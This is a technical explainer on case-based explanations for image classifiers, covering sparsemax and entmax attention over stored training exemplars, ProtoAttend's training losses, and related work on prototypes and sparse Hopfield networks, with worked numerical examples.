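# Sparsemax attention over stored exemplars: case-based explanations for image classifiers

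## What it means to explain a classification by showing stored exemplars

Some image classifiers keep a set of training images, the *store*. They compare each new image with the stored ones, give each stored image a weight, and compute the answer from the weighted mix. If most of the weights are exactly zero, only a handful of stored images contribute to the answer, and a person can look at all of them. Showing these images, called *exemplars*, with their weights is one way to explain the decision.

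Suppose such a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and displays three training photographs next to the label, with weights 0.65, 0.22 and 0.08. A few other stored images share the remaining 0.05, and the rest, perhaps tens of thousands, have weight zero. A person can now judge whether the bird with weight 0.65 really resembles the new one, and whether the resemblance is in, say, the outline of the body or only the sky behind it. They can also notice if the exemplar with the most weight is a mislabelled aeroplane.

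*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019; journal version 2020) describes a classifier that relates each input to a large set of training examples and decides from a weighted mix of them. Arık and Pfister tested it on images, text and tables. *Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) replaces the last layer of an existing image classifier with a module that attends to a small random sample of training images, 100 in the main experiments. The module also passes the input's own embedding (the vector the network computes from the picture) to the final step, so a decision need not rest on the exemplars alone.

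A real text display from ProtoAttend looks much like the invented one. The input was a short description of a moth from Madagascar, and the three exemplars, weighted 0.45, 0.32 and 0.22, described other moths. With small colour photographs, Arık and Pfister noticed that birds tended to share their exemplars' body shape, while aeroplanes shared the look of the sky. This is their own interpretation of a few pictures, but it illustrates what one hopes to learn from such a display.

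### How the weights come about

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because two photographs of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. The classifier therefore starts with an *encoder*, a neural network that turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers, the *embedding*. Training adjusts the encoder until the embeddings contain the information needed to classify the images. The same encoder processes the input and the stored images, so their embeddings can be compared.

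The comparison itself uses *attention*, a mechanism that neural networks for language made popular. A library is a fair analogy. A reader arrives with a request (the *query*), matches it against catalogue entries (the *keys*), and takes home the contents of the books (the *values*). In ProtoAttend a small additional layer computes each of these three vectors from the encoder's output: a query for the input, and a key and a value for every stored image. With the query written as q, the key of stored image j as k_j, and their common length as d, the matching score is

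s_j = (q · k_j) / √d.

The dot product q · k_j is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the division keeps the scores in a manageable range. Memory Wrap has no separate queries and keys. It uses the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which depends only on the angle between them.

Scores can be any size, so a further function turns them into *attention weights* p_j that are never negative and sum to one. The usual choice is *softmax*, p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i). An exponential is always above zero, so softmax gives some weight to every stored image, however unlike the input it is. *Sparsemax* instead sets the low-scoring weights to exactly zero. The images whose weights stay above zero form the *support* of the decision. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) points out that sparsemax in Memory Wrap creates a group of stored images with no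 effect on the decision, and that this group would be empty with any softer function. The network then classifies each image in the support as if it were an input. An image in the support is a *counterexample* if the network assigns it to a different class from the input, even though the two are close.

Finally, the classifier multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum, Σ_j p_j v_j, to the *output layer*, which computes one score per class. In ProtoAttend the output layer is linear and the weights sum to one, so each class score is a sum of contributions from single images. The score for "bird" equals 0.65 times the score that the exemplar with the largest weight would produce by itself, plus 0.22 times the score of the next, and so on.

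Still, an exemplar's share of the mix may differ from its share of the score. An exemplar with weight 0.22 that would score 6 for "bird" on its own adds 1.32, slightly more than an exemplar with weight 0.65 that would score only 2. Arık and Pfister's design principle is that heavier exemplars should contribute more, but a weighted sum does not guarantee this. The exemplars' labels are also left out of the mix, so an image labelled "aeroplane" can push the answer towards "bird" if its value vector lies on the "bird" side of the decision boundary.

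### Three things that go by the name "prototype"

Arık and Pfister call their exemplars prototypes, which invites confusion with two other families of classifier. Li, Liu and colleagues already called the word "overloaded" in their 2017 paper *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, and it is no less overloaded now.

Their own prototypes are vectors that the network learns. For handwritten digits they used 15 prototypes, each 40 numbers long, and the same 15 served for every input. The network measures the squared distance from the input's embedding to each prototype and computes the class scores from weighted sums of these distances. It reached 99.22% accuracy on the test digits. One term in the training loss pulls every prototype towards some encoded training image, and another pulls every encoded training image towards some prototype. A prototype still may not match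 the encoding of any one image, so a second network, a decoder, turns it into a picture. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that decoding fails to give realistic pictures when the training data are natural photographs.

ProtoPNet, by Chen and colleagues, uses parts of images as prototypes. It learns ten for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species in their main test, and each represents a small patch such as a head or a wing bar. The network compares every prototype with each patch in a 7-by-7 grid of the input and keeps the best match. In their example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so no decoder is necessary. *Comprehensive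 Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet with two successors, ProtoPool and PIPNet, using 22 metrics.

Below, "exemplar" means a training image that received a non-zero weight in a particular decision, and "learned prototype" means a vector of the kind learned by Li and colleagues or by Chen and colleagues. ProtoAttend and Memory Wrap select whole training images anew for each input and learn no prototypes of either kind.

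A person can see everything the digit classifier compares its inputs with by looking at its 15 learned prototypes, but no such overview exists for a classifier that may draw on any of thousands of images. ProtoPNet can also mark the region of the input that matched, whereas with a whole-image exemplar the viewer has to guess which part matched. The advantage of an exemplar is that it is a real picture with a known label and origin, and a person can look at it without any reconstruction.

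### Explanations inside the decision and explanations after it

Similar training images can be shown alongside any classifier's answer, even if the classifier never used them. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys such *post-hoc* methods, which people apply to a model after training. The simplest method finds the training images nearest to the input. Comparing pixels reveals more about the data than about the model, so Caruana and colleagues proposed measuring distance between the trained network's own features, taken from its last hidden layer. "Twin systems" extend this idea by pairing a neural network with a separate, transparent case-based program that supplies the examples. Influence functions, another post-hoc method, estimate which training images most affected the model's parameters.

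If the nearest neighbour is removed from a post-hoc lookup, the next nearest image takes its place and the prediction stays the same, because it never depended on the collection. Removing the exemplar with weight 0.65 from a ProtoAttend model's store changes the mix of exemplars used to make the prediction, and perhaps the predicted class too.

Li and colleagues gave the main argument for building the explanation into the classifier. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate modelling effort, and it may be easy to produce several conflicting but equally convincing accounts of one decision, none of them the real reason. Post-hoc methods do have practical advantages, because they work on models already in use and don't affect accuracy. A classifier that decides from a weighted mix of embeddings, however, needs the mixing to be part of its training. Arık and Pfister argue that adding the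 mixing to a finished classifier performs badly, since ordinary training doesn't push the classifier to arrange its embeddings so that mixtures of them make sense.

Even when exemplars are built into the classifier, they do not fully explain its decisions. The encoder remains an opaque network, and all the training images have influenced its parameters, including those that get weight zero for a given input. Arık and Pfister concede this and claim only that the exemplars with large weights dominate the decision. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that comparing inputs with reference cases does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier. In their view, interpretability depends on how the designers constrain the references, tie them to real data and validate them.

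### Where the method comes from

The oldest precursor is case-based reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by adapting the solution of an old one. Poché and colleagues describe the standard cycle, which comes from Aamodt and Plaza: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution where it does not fit, and retain the new case for later. Attention over a store performs the first two steps. It retrieves cases by matching queries with keys and reuses them by mixing their values. Neither ProtoAttend nor Memory Wrap revises anything or adds the new case to the store.

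From statistics comes the idea that a few well-chosen samples can stand in for a data set. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, wanted a "condensed view" of the data that a specialist could read through, and Arık and Pfister took over the phrase. Most statistical work on interpretable classifiers had looked for sparsity in the variables, for example a few decisive pixels. Bien and Tibshirani looked for sparsity in the samples. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and choose the set of candidates that minimises

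(points with no prototype of their own class nearby) + (coverings by a prototype of another class) + λ · (number of prototypes).

They usually set λ to one over the number of training points, which is small enough that the last term only breaks ties. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for large data sets, so they add prototypes greedily, one at a time. On 7,291 handwritten digits from US ZIP codes, the method picked many more zeros than ones because people write zeros in more ways. It produces a single list of prototypes for the whole data set, whereas ProtoAttend makes a new short list for each input, which is better suited to explaining a single prediction than to summarizing the data.

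The weighted mix has its closest precedent in few-shot learning, where a classifier has to recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. The Matching Networks of Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, predict with the formula

ŷ = Σ_i a(x̂, x_i) y_i,

in which x̂ is the new image, the x_i are the labelled examples, the y_i are their labels, and a is a softmax over cosine similarities. If the exemplars with weights 0.65 and 0.22 both carried the label "bird", they would contribute 0.87 to the probability of "bird". As Vinyals and colleagues point out, the formula turns into a nearest-neighbour rule when a gives zero to the furthest examples and a constant to the rest. (Their "support set" is the full set of labelled examples, so it corresponds to the store and not to the support in the sense above.) ProtoAttend mixes value vectors where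 Matching Networks mix labels, and its purpose differs as well: it classifies into classes that it saw in training, and the examples are there to make the decision more robust and easier to inspect.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look up the training examples nearest to an input in the network's internal representations. They take disagreement among these neighbours as a sign that the training data lend the prediction little support, and they also use the neighbours as an explanation that people can read. ProtoAttend keeps both uses but replaces the fixed number of neighbours with learned weights.

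### Few, faithful and useful

Three demands follow from this, and an explanation can meet one but fail another. First, the exemplars have to be few, because people won't look through thousands of images to understand one label. Arık and Pfister support this demand by citing George Miller's 1956 paper on how little people can process at once. One measure is the *exemplar count*, the number of exemplars needed to reach a given share of the total weight, counting from the largest weight down. In the invented bird example, one exemplar is enough to reach 50%, and three are needed to reach 90% or 95%.

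The exemplars also have to be faithful, meaning that the displayed images and their weights should reflect what produced the decision. A post-hoc lookup can show three convincing images of birds that had no part in it. A built-in explanation can also be unfaithful, for instance if a Memory Wrap model relies on the input's own embedding and hardly uses the mix of exemplars. Checking faithfulness takes experiments that change the exemplars and record what happens to the output, because the images alone don't reveal it. Such experiments are rare. Among 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging, Le and colleagues found 26 that offered explicit explanations by parts or cases, and only four of these tested whether the explanations were faithful.

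Exemplars also have to be useful to the person who sees them. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, but an explanation that convinces people of a wrong answer does harm. They add that even a faithful exemplar can mislead. If two objects are both red and round, a viewer may think the model relied on colour when it relied on shape. Schlinge and colleagues conclude from earlier user studies that, for ProtoPNet and its relatives, confirmation bias and subjective understanding make it hard for people to guess the model's prediction correctly, and that the models are not yet reliable enough to assist human decisions.

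## Turning similarity scores into a few non-zero weights

How the classifier turns its matching scores s_j into weights determines how many images a person must look at afterwards. Softmax gives every stored image a non-zero weight, so a store of 50,000 images yields 50,000 exemplars. A common fix is to discard weights below a small cutoff, but someone has to choose the cutoff, and if the display merely hides the low-weight images, they still contribute to the decision.

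Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed sparsemax, a function that computes its own cutoff from each list of scores.

### The closest point on the simplex

A list of weights that are non-negative and sum to one is a point in a geometric figure, the *probability simplex*. For two stored images the simplex is a line segment. For three it is a triangle, and each corner stands for putting all the weight on one image. The list of scores is a point in the same space, but it usually lies outside the figure. Sparsemax returns the point of the simplex closest to it:

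sparsemax(s) = argmin_p ‖p − s‖², with p in the simplex.

The closest point often lies on an edge or at a corner, where some of the weights are exactly zero.

There is no need to search for this point, because the solution always has the form p_j = max(s_j − τ, 0). The threshold τ is the same for all images and takes the one value that makes the weights sum to one. Martins and Astudillo give a short algorithm for it:

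1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, s_(1) ≥ s_(2) ≥ …
2. Find the largest rank r for which 1 + r · s_(r) > s_(1) + … + s_(r). The images up to this rank form the support.
3. Set τ = (s_(1) + … + s_(r) − 1) / r.

Suppose five stored images have the scores (1.2, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1, −0.4). At rank 3 the left side of the test is 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1 and the sum on the right is 2.9, so the third image passes. At rank 4 the left side is 1.4 and the sum is 3.0, so the fourth image fails. The threshold is (2.9 − 1)/3 = 0.633, and the weights are (0.567, 0.367, 0.067, 0, 0). Softmax turns the same scores into (0.338, 0.277, 0.205, 0.112, 0.068), which leaves 18% of the weight on the two worst matches.

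Among images with non-zero weights, sparsemax preserves the differences between scores. The first two scores differ by 0.2, and so do their weights. Softmax shrinks these differences. Martins and Astudillo prove that two softmax weights never differ by more than half the difference between their scores. Both functions keep the images in order of score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights.

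The test in step 2 is easier to reason about after some rearranging. The image at rank r belongs to the support if

(s_(1) − s_(r)) + (s_(2) − s_(r)) + … + (s_(r−1) − s_(r)) < 1.

In words, an image gets some weight only if the amounts by which better matches outscore it add up to less than 1. This total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for the third image above and 1.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.6 for the fourth. An image's weight therefore depends on the other images' scores as well as its own. If the store held two more images with score 1.0, the third image's total would rise to 1.4 and its weight would fall to zero, although its similarity to the input would be unchanged.

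Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, explain the difference between the two functions in another way. Both choose the weights that maximise Σ_j p_j s_j + H(p), where H is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. The sum alone would put everything on the best match, and the entropy rewards sharing. Softmax uses the Shannon entropy, −Σ_j p_j log p_j, and sparsemax uses the Gini entropy, ½ Σ_j p_j (1 − p_j). As an image's weight leaves zero, the Shannon entropy grows at an infinite rate, so it always pays to give every image a little. The Gini entropy grows at a rate of only ½, and for a poor enough match the loss in the first sum outweighs this gain. (ProtoAttend's entropy penalty is a separate device, a term in the training loss that pushes the weight onto fewer images.)

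### The scale of the scores sets the number of exemplars

If all the scores double, their order stays the same but every lead doubles too, and fewer images pass the test. The five scores from the example give these weights when multiplied by different factors:

| Factor | Sparsemax weights | Softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.336, 0.296, 0.236, 0.116, 0.016 | 0.228, 0.219, 0.206, 0.183, 0.165 |
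| 1 | 0.567, 0.367, 0.067, 0, 0 | 0.338, 0.277, 0.205, 0.112, 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.457, 0.306, 0.168, 0.051, 0.019 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.688, 0.253, 0.056, 0.003, 0.0002 |

The same five images can thus produce anywhere from five exemplars to one. *SparseMAP* (2018) describes this geometrically, noting that larger scores make the closest point more likely to lie on the boundary of the simplex. When Martins and Astudillo used sparsemax to predict several labels per item, they multiplied the label scores by a constant at test time to get sparser answers, and found that this helped.

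A small number of exemplars is therefore not, by itself, evidence that only a few stored images resemble the input. In ProtoAttend, training partly determines the scale of the similarity scores. The division by √d is fixed, but training can lengthen the query and key vectors, which enlarges their dot products. This can't happen in Memory Wrap because its cosine similarity ignores vector length.

A decision rests on a single exemplar when the second-best match fails the test, meaning s_(1) − s_(2) ≥ 1. In the last row of the table, the lead has grown from 0.2 to exactly 1, the minimum required. If m images tie for the top score, their leads over the next image are equal, so that image gets zero weight if it scores at least 1/m below them. With ten images tied, a gap of 0.1 excludes the rest. Martins and Astudillo prove both rules.

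Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so a lead of 1 is large. If the best match scores 0.9, the runner-up has to score −0.1 or less, which means its embedding points at least slightly away from the input's. This will hardly ever happen in a store with several images of each class. La Rosa and colleagues apply sparsemax directly to the cosines, without scaling them up, and their 100 stored images include about ten from each of ten classes.

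If the ten images of the right class all score 0.9 and the other ninety score 0.8 or less, sparsemax gives each of the ten a weight of 0.1 and the rest zero. If the encoder separates the classes badly and the other ninety score 0.85, all 100 images get non-zero weights, 0.055 for each of the ten and 0.005 for each of the ninety. With unscaled cosines, sparsemax can therefore exclude the wrong classes if the encoder separates them well, but it is unlikely to select only one or two images. Multiplying the cosines by a constant β > 1 before applying sparsemax would make it more selective. With β = 10, an exemplar that leads all others by 0.1 would receive all the weight.

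### Images outside the support get no training signal

Training adjusts the network by following derivatives backwards from the loss, so it needs to know how each weight responds to each score. For sparsemax these derivatives, which together form the *Jacobian*, are very simple. With S for the support and |S| for the number of images in it,

∂p_i/∂s_j = 1 − 1/|S| if i = j, and −1/|S| if i ≠ j, for i and j both in S,

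and zero if either image lies outside S. In the example |S| is 3. Raising the first score by 0.03 raises that image's weight by 0.02 and lowers the other two by 0.01 each. Raising the fourth score by 0.03 changes nothing. The corresponding softmax derivatives, p_i(1 − p_i) and −p_i p_j, may be tiny but are never exactly zero.

A stored image with zero weight therefore gets no gradient through its weight at that training step, and none through its value vector, which the mix multiplies by zero. Suppose a stored bird would be an excellent match, but the half-trained encoder places it too far from the input. A softmax step could pull the two slightly closer, whereas a sparsemax step has no direct effect on the stored bird. The bird may not stay excluded, because the same encoder processes all the images, so every update moves the bird's embedding a little. It may also enter the support for another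 input.

When the support contains only one image, the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, so no score receives any gradient. The same problem arises if a network picks the image with the highest score, an approach that *SparseMAP* calls unsuitable for direct use in attention. If a designer scales up the scores until every decision rests on one exemplar, the network can no longer learn through the weights which exemplar to prefer, though it can still learn through the value of the exemplar it already has.

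Peters and colleagues also note that the Jacobian depends on which images are in the support but not on how they share the weight, so it is the same for (0.99, 0.01, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5, 0). An exemplar with 1% of the weight can therefore gain or lose weight as fast as one with 99%. The backward step takes little computation because, once the support is known, the amount depends on the number of images in the support and not on the size of the store. This saves an image classifier only a little, since encoding thousands of stored images takes far more computation than weighting them.

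### Entmax, the family between softmax and sparsemax

Peters and colleagues generalised both functions with a parameter α. For α above 1, *entmax* computes

p_j = max((α − 1)s_j − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1)),

again with the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Sparsemax is the case α = 2, and softmax is the limit as α approaches 1. At α = 1.5 the scores from the example become (0.462, 0.336, 0.185, 0.017, 0). That is one exemplar more than with sparsemax, though its weight is below 2%.

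A single exemplar takes all the weight only if its score leads every other by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 2 at α = 1.5. Unscaled cosines range from −1 to 1, so one image would have to match the input perfectly while all the others pointed in exactly the opposite direction. Below α = 2, the derivatives depend on how the exemplars share the weight, and Peters and colleagues suggest that this makes them more informative for training. Images outside the support still get no gradient. Peters and colleagues found an exact sorting method for α = 1.5, and for other values they find the threshold by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

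Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from language tasks. Martins and Astudillo trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its test accuracy was 82.08% with softmax attention and 82.20% with sparsemax. Peters and colleagues trained networks to inflect words, such as turning "draw" into "drawn". With a softmax output layer, replacing softmax with sparsemax in the attention lowered average accuracy from 93.15% to 90.98% in the condition with more training data. With a 1.5-entmax output layer, the same replacement lowered it by about 0.3 points. Attention in these tasks is over the words or letters of one input, which are far fewer than the images in a training store. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to how sparsity affects an exemplar classifier's accuracy.

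Entmax has since been used in larger language models. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) recommends it for attention because it can set weights to exactly zero, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) applies it to long texts. *EntmaxKV* (2026) uses the threshold τ directly, since a piece of text contributes to the attention if and only if its scaled score exceeds τ.

### Exact retrieval in sparse Hopfield networks

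The strongest mathematical results on sparse weights over a store come from research on memory. A *Hopfield network*, named after a 1982 model, stores a set of patterns and recovers the right one from a damaged copy. Modern versions compare the damaged copy q with each stored pattern x_j, turn the scores β q · x_j into weights, and replace q with the weighted sum of the patterns. They can repeat this step until q stops changing. Each step is attention with the stored patterns as both keys and values.

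Softmax gives every stored pattern some weight, so the network comes close to the right pattern without reaching it exactly. It may also settle on a blend of several patterns. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) replaced softmax with sparsemax and proved a tighter bound on the error. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) then proved that the error can be exactly zero.

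Their condition is the lead of 1 in a different notation. Sparsemax puts all the weight on x_i if its score β q · x_i is at least 1 above every other score, or equivalently if

q · (x_i − x_j) ≥ 1/β for every other pattern x_j.

The mix is then x_i itself, after a single step. If q is already x_i, the network stays there only if the stored patterns are separated enough that x_i · x_i exceeds every other x_i · x_j by at least 1/β. If q is a damaged copy within a distance ε of x_i, and all the patterns have length M, the damage can shrink the difference between two dot products by at most 2Mε, so a separation of 1/β + 2Mε is enough.

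Even with these demands, the number of patterns that the network can store and retrieve exactly grows like (2/√3)^D, where D is the number of dimensions, if the patterns are placed as favourably as possible on a sphere. The sphere's radius M must satisfy M² > 2/β. Cosine similarity amounts to scaling all vectors to length 1, so β would have to be greater than 2. Memory Wrap in effect uses β = 1, so this guarantee does not cover it. For example, if the input is itself a stored image, its copy has a cosine of 1, but another image with a cosine of 0.9 still gets 45% of the weight if all the others score below 0.45.

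Santos and colleagues also tested the effect of the scale β, using the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as the stored images and the test images as queries. At β = 0.1, the sparsemax network ended on a single stored image for 88.1% of the queries, compared with 69.2% for 1.5-entmax and 3.5% for softmax, for which they ignored weights of 0.01 or less. The softmax network still mixed more than ten images for 85.5% of the queries. At β = 1, the shares ending on a single image were 100%, 99.9% and 97.8%, respectively. Raising β tenfold therefore increased the share for softmax more than replacing softmax with sparsemax at β = 0.1 did, although softmax's small weights never became exactly zero. Sparsemax could presumably pick out single images even at β = 0.1 because dot products over hundreds of pixels are much larger than cosines.

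Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, extended the tests to small colour photographs. They gave the networks damaged images and counted a retrieval as successful if its cosine similarity to the original exceeded 0.9. At β = 0.1, the success rate rose with α on all three image collections.

ProtoAttend and Memory Wrap take only one step, and the one-step result applies to them too. If one stored image's similarity score is far enough above the rest, the output is that image's value vector alone. The theorem guarantees that no other image contributes, but not that this image belongs to the right class. Hopfield researchers usually treat a blend of patterns as a failure, whereas an exemplar classifier blends on purpose, and several stored images of birds may be better evidence for the answer "bird" than one.

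### Fixing the number of exemplars in advance

*Top-k* is a simpler way to get few exemplars. It keeps the k highest scores, applies softmax to them and gives everything else zero weight. With k = 3, the example yields (0.412, 0.338, 0.250, 0, 0). The third image, which sparsemax nearly excludes, gets a quarter of the weight.

Top-k always returns k images, whereas sparsemax returns all hundred if a hundred stored images match the input equally well. But top-k includes poor matches when good ones are scarce and leaves out good ones when they are plentiful. Its weights can also jump. With k = 2, the third image in the example has no weight while its score is below the second image's score of 1.0. Once it passes that score, its weight jumps to about 45% and the second image's weight drops to zero. Sparsemax weights change gradually, so a tiny change to the input cannot suddenly replace an exemplar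 that has a large weight.

It is less clear whether letting the number of exemplars vary improves accuracy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* compares ordinary nearest-neighbour voting, in which the k closest stored images vote with their labels, with a version in which every image with a non-zero sparsemax weight votes. The second version is meant to avoid choosing k, but on photographs of house numbers, results were mostly similar across values of k, so there was little to gain from choosing it well.

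*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for sparsemax in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned concepts. In one illustration, sparsemax selected six concepts for complex images and two for simple ones. With 3,072 concepts, its autoencoder's reconstruction error on web text was 0.005, against 0.014 for top-k. But Wang and colleagues also redesigned the autoencoder around attention, so sparsemax cannot be credited with the whole improvement.

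Santos and colleagues modified the projection so that, once the weights are rescaled to sum to one, no stored pattern can have more than 1/k of the total. At least k patterns therefore share the weight, and more can if their scores are close. On the handwritten digits with β = 1, setting k = 4 gave exactly four patterns non-zero weight for 99.3% of the queries.

They then tested the method on a task with a known number of relevant items: deciding whether a bag of digits contained at least K nines. For K = 5, setting k to 5 gave 95.1% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for sparsemax and 89.0% for softmax. For K = 1, softmax did best with 98.4%, half a percentage point ahead of sparsemax. Knowing the right number clearly helped when several items mattered. A classifier that searches its training images for support doesn't have this number, since one photograph may closely resemble a single stored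 image and the next may resemble fifty.

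## Training a classifier that decides from exemplars: ProtoAttend

Sparsemax turns scores into weights, but it cannot make the scores meaningful. The network has to learn which stored images deserve a high score, and how to represent images so that a mix of them still leads to the right class. Arık and Pfister (2020), in *ProtoAttend*, start from six principles that the trained classifier should satisfy:

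1. The encoder turns each image into a vector that contains everything the decision needs.
2. The output layer gives the right class when it receives the input's own vector, as in an ordinary classifier.
3. The same output layer gives the right class when it receives a weighted mix of the stored images' vectors.
4. Stored images with larger weights contribute more to the decision.
5. Only a few weights are above zero, and the designer can control how many.
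6. The weights depend on how the input relates to each stored image, and the network learns this relation instead of using a fixed distance.

An ordinary classifier already has an encoder and an output layer that classify the input well, and sparsemax keeps the number of exemplars small. The model must still learn to give weight to relevant images and to produce vectors that can be classified correctly after they are mixed.

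### One training step

Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. On this collection, a single training step of ProtoAttend goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 training images at random as inputs, and another 1,024 as candidates. The candidates serve as the store for this step only.
2. Run all 1,152 images through the same encoder, a standard 32-layer image network (a ResNet), which turns each image into 256 numbers.
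3. From these numbers, compute a query and a value for every input, and a key and a value for every candidate. Queries and keys are 16 numbers long, values 64.
4. Score every input against every candidate with the scaled dot product, in which √d is √16 = 4. This makes 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 scores.
5. Turn each input's 1,024 scores into weights with softmax or sparsemax.
6. Average the candidates' values using these weights.
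7. Apply the output layer, compute the loss, and adjust the encoder, the small layers after it and the output layer to reduce the loss.

The query, key and value layers each consist of one set of connections and a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The values also go through layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector to a standard range. Arık and Pfister added it to stabilise training. It should also keep the value vectors at similar lengths, so that an exemplar cannot dominate the mix just because its numbers are larger.

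Because the candidates change at every step, the network can't learn to rely on particular stored images and has to learn what makes a good match in general. It also can't rely on finding the input itself among the candidates. The published pseudo-code allows the same image to appear in both batches, but the chance for any one input is only about 1,024 in 60,000, or 1.7%. After training, the store is fixed and much larger, and the classifier needs to compute its keys and values only once.

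### Three answers for every input

During training, the output layer g produces several answers for each input, which differ in how much they depend on the exemplars. With v for the input's own value, the answer is

ŷ(α) = g((1 − α) v + α Σ_j p_j v_j).

At α = 0 the exemplars drop out and the network is an ordinary classifier. At α = 1 the input's own value drops out and the answer comes from the exemplars alone. At α = 0.5 each side supplies half. Writing L(α) for the cross-entropy of the answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, the loss is

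L(0) + L(0.5) + L(1).

Suppose the input is a boot and there are only three classes. The output layer might produce these scores:

| α | Boot | Sneaker | Bag | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.349 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.066 |

The exemplars indicate the right answer, but the network classifies the boot itself as a sneaker. Most of the total loss of 1.764 comes from this error, so the update mainly changes how the network treats the boot's own value. Arık and Pfister justify the answer at α = 0.5 by saying that the input should matter more than any other image. With α at 0.5 or below, no single exemplar can have a larger share than the input.

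Besides the entropy penalty, one other optional term can join the loss. It rewards weight on candidates that have the same label as the input:

L_conf = −(average over the inputs of Σ_j p_j · [candidate j has the input's label]),

where the bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. On Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Arık and Pfister multiply this term by 0.1 when they use it. It is the only part of training in which the candidates' labels play any role. They found it too weak to train a network from scratch, though it sometimes improved the results.

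### Accurate decisions from meaningless exemplars

To find out which loss terms are necessary, Arık and Pfister trained the network on Fashion-MNIST with six losses, using softmax attention. The last column below gives the label agreement, which is the average share of attention weight on stored images whose label equals the predicted class. It is the sum of two figures that they report separately, for a reason explained below.

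| Training loss | Accuracy from the input alone (α = 0) | Accuracy from the exemplars alone (α = 1) | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L(0) | 94.28% | 13.13% | 22% |
| L(1) | 10.92% | 94.21% | 11% |
| L(0.5) | 94.01% | 94.25% | 98% |
| L(0) + L(1) | 94.37% | 94.38% | 98% |
| Gradual shift from L(0) to L(1) | 94.14% | 94.18% | 98% |
| L(0) + L(0.5) + L(1) | 94.37% | 94.45% | 98% |

Training on L(0) alone is ordinary supervised learning. The exemplars then give the right class for only 13.13% of the test images, compared with 10% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the mixing has to be part of training, because at α = 0 the weights p_j don't affect the answer, so the query and key layers receive no gradient and keep their random starting values. A lookup that compared the trained values with each other would probably have done much better. Arık and Pfister describe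 nearest-neighbour search as a special case of their method, in which queries, keys and values are the same vector and training uses only α = 0.

When the classifier is trained on L(1) alone, its exemplars give the right class for 94.21% of the test images, about as many as with any other loss. But only about a tenth of the weight is on images of the predicted class, as one would expect if the classifier chose its exemplars without regard to their labels. The exemplars offered to explain why a picture was classified as "trousers" would mostly be shoes, bags and shirts.

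Arık and Pfister explain that a network can classify perfectly by attending to an arbitrary other class. For example, it might attend to boots when the input is a pair of trousers, and to bags when the input is a boot. The output layer then only has to map boot values to "trousers" and bag values to "boot". Changing the candidates at every step doesn't prevent this, because the network can use any images of boots.

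Ten classes can be paired with ten classes in 3,628,800 ways, and L(1) can be equally low for all of them. A random pairing matches one class with itself on average, so label agreement would be about 10%. Accuracy at α = 0 would also be about 10%, because the output layer would classify an input correctly from its own value only if the input's class were paired with itself. The measured label agreement is 10.5% and the accuracy is 10.92%. These figures don't prove that the network learned a strict pairing, because it could produce similar ones if each class attended to a mixture of others.

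Such exemplars do produce the decision. Without the boots in the store, the classifier could no longer recognise trousers. The exemplars would therefore pass a test of faithfulness, and the classifier a test of accuracy, but a person would learn nothing useful from seeing the boots.

Adding L(0) prevents this because the network processes inputs and stored images in the same way. L(0) trains the output layer to classify a boot's own value as "boot". Stored boots then push the mix towards "boot", so attending to them no longer helps the network recognise trousers. To keep L(1) low as well, the network has to put its weight on images of the right class. With both losses, label agreement rises to 98%.

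Training begins with L(0) alone and slowly replaces it with L(1), so by the end the input's own answer has almost no weight in the loss. Label agreement is nevertheless 98%. Apparently L(0) is needed mainly at the start, to tie the values to their classes, and later training on the exemplars alone does not undo this.

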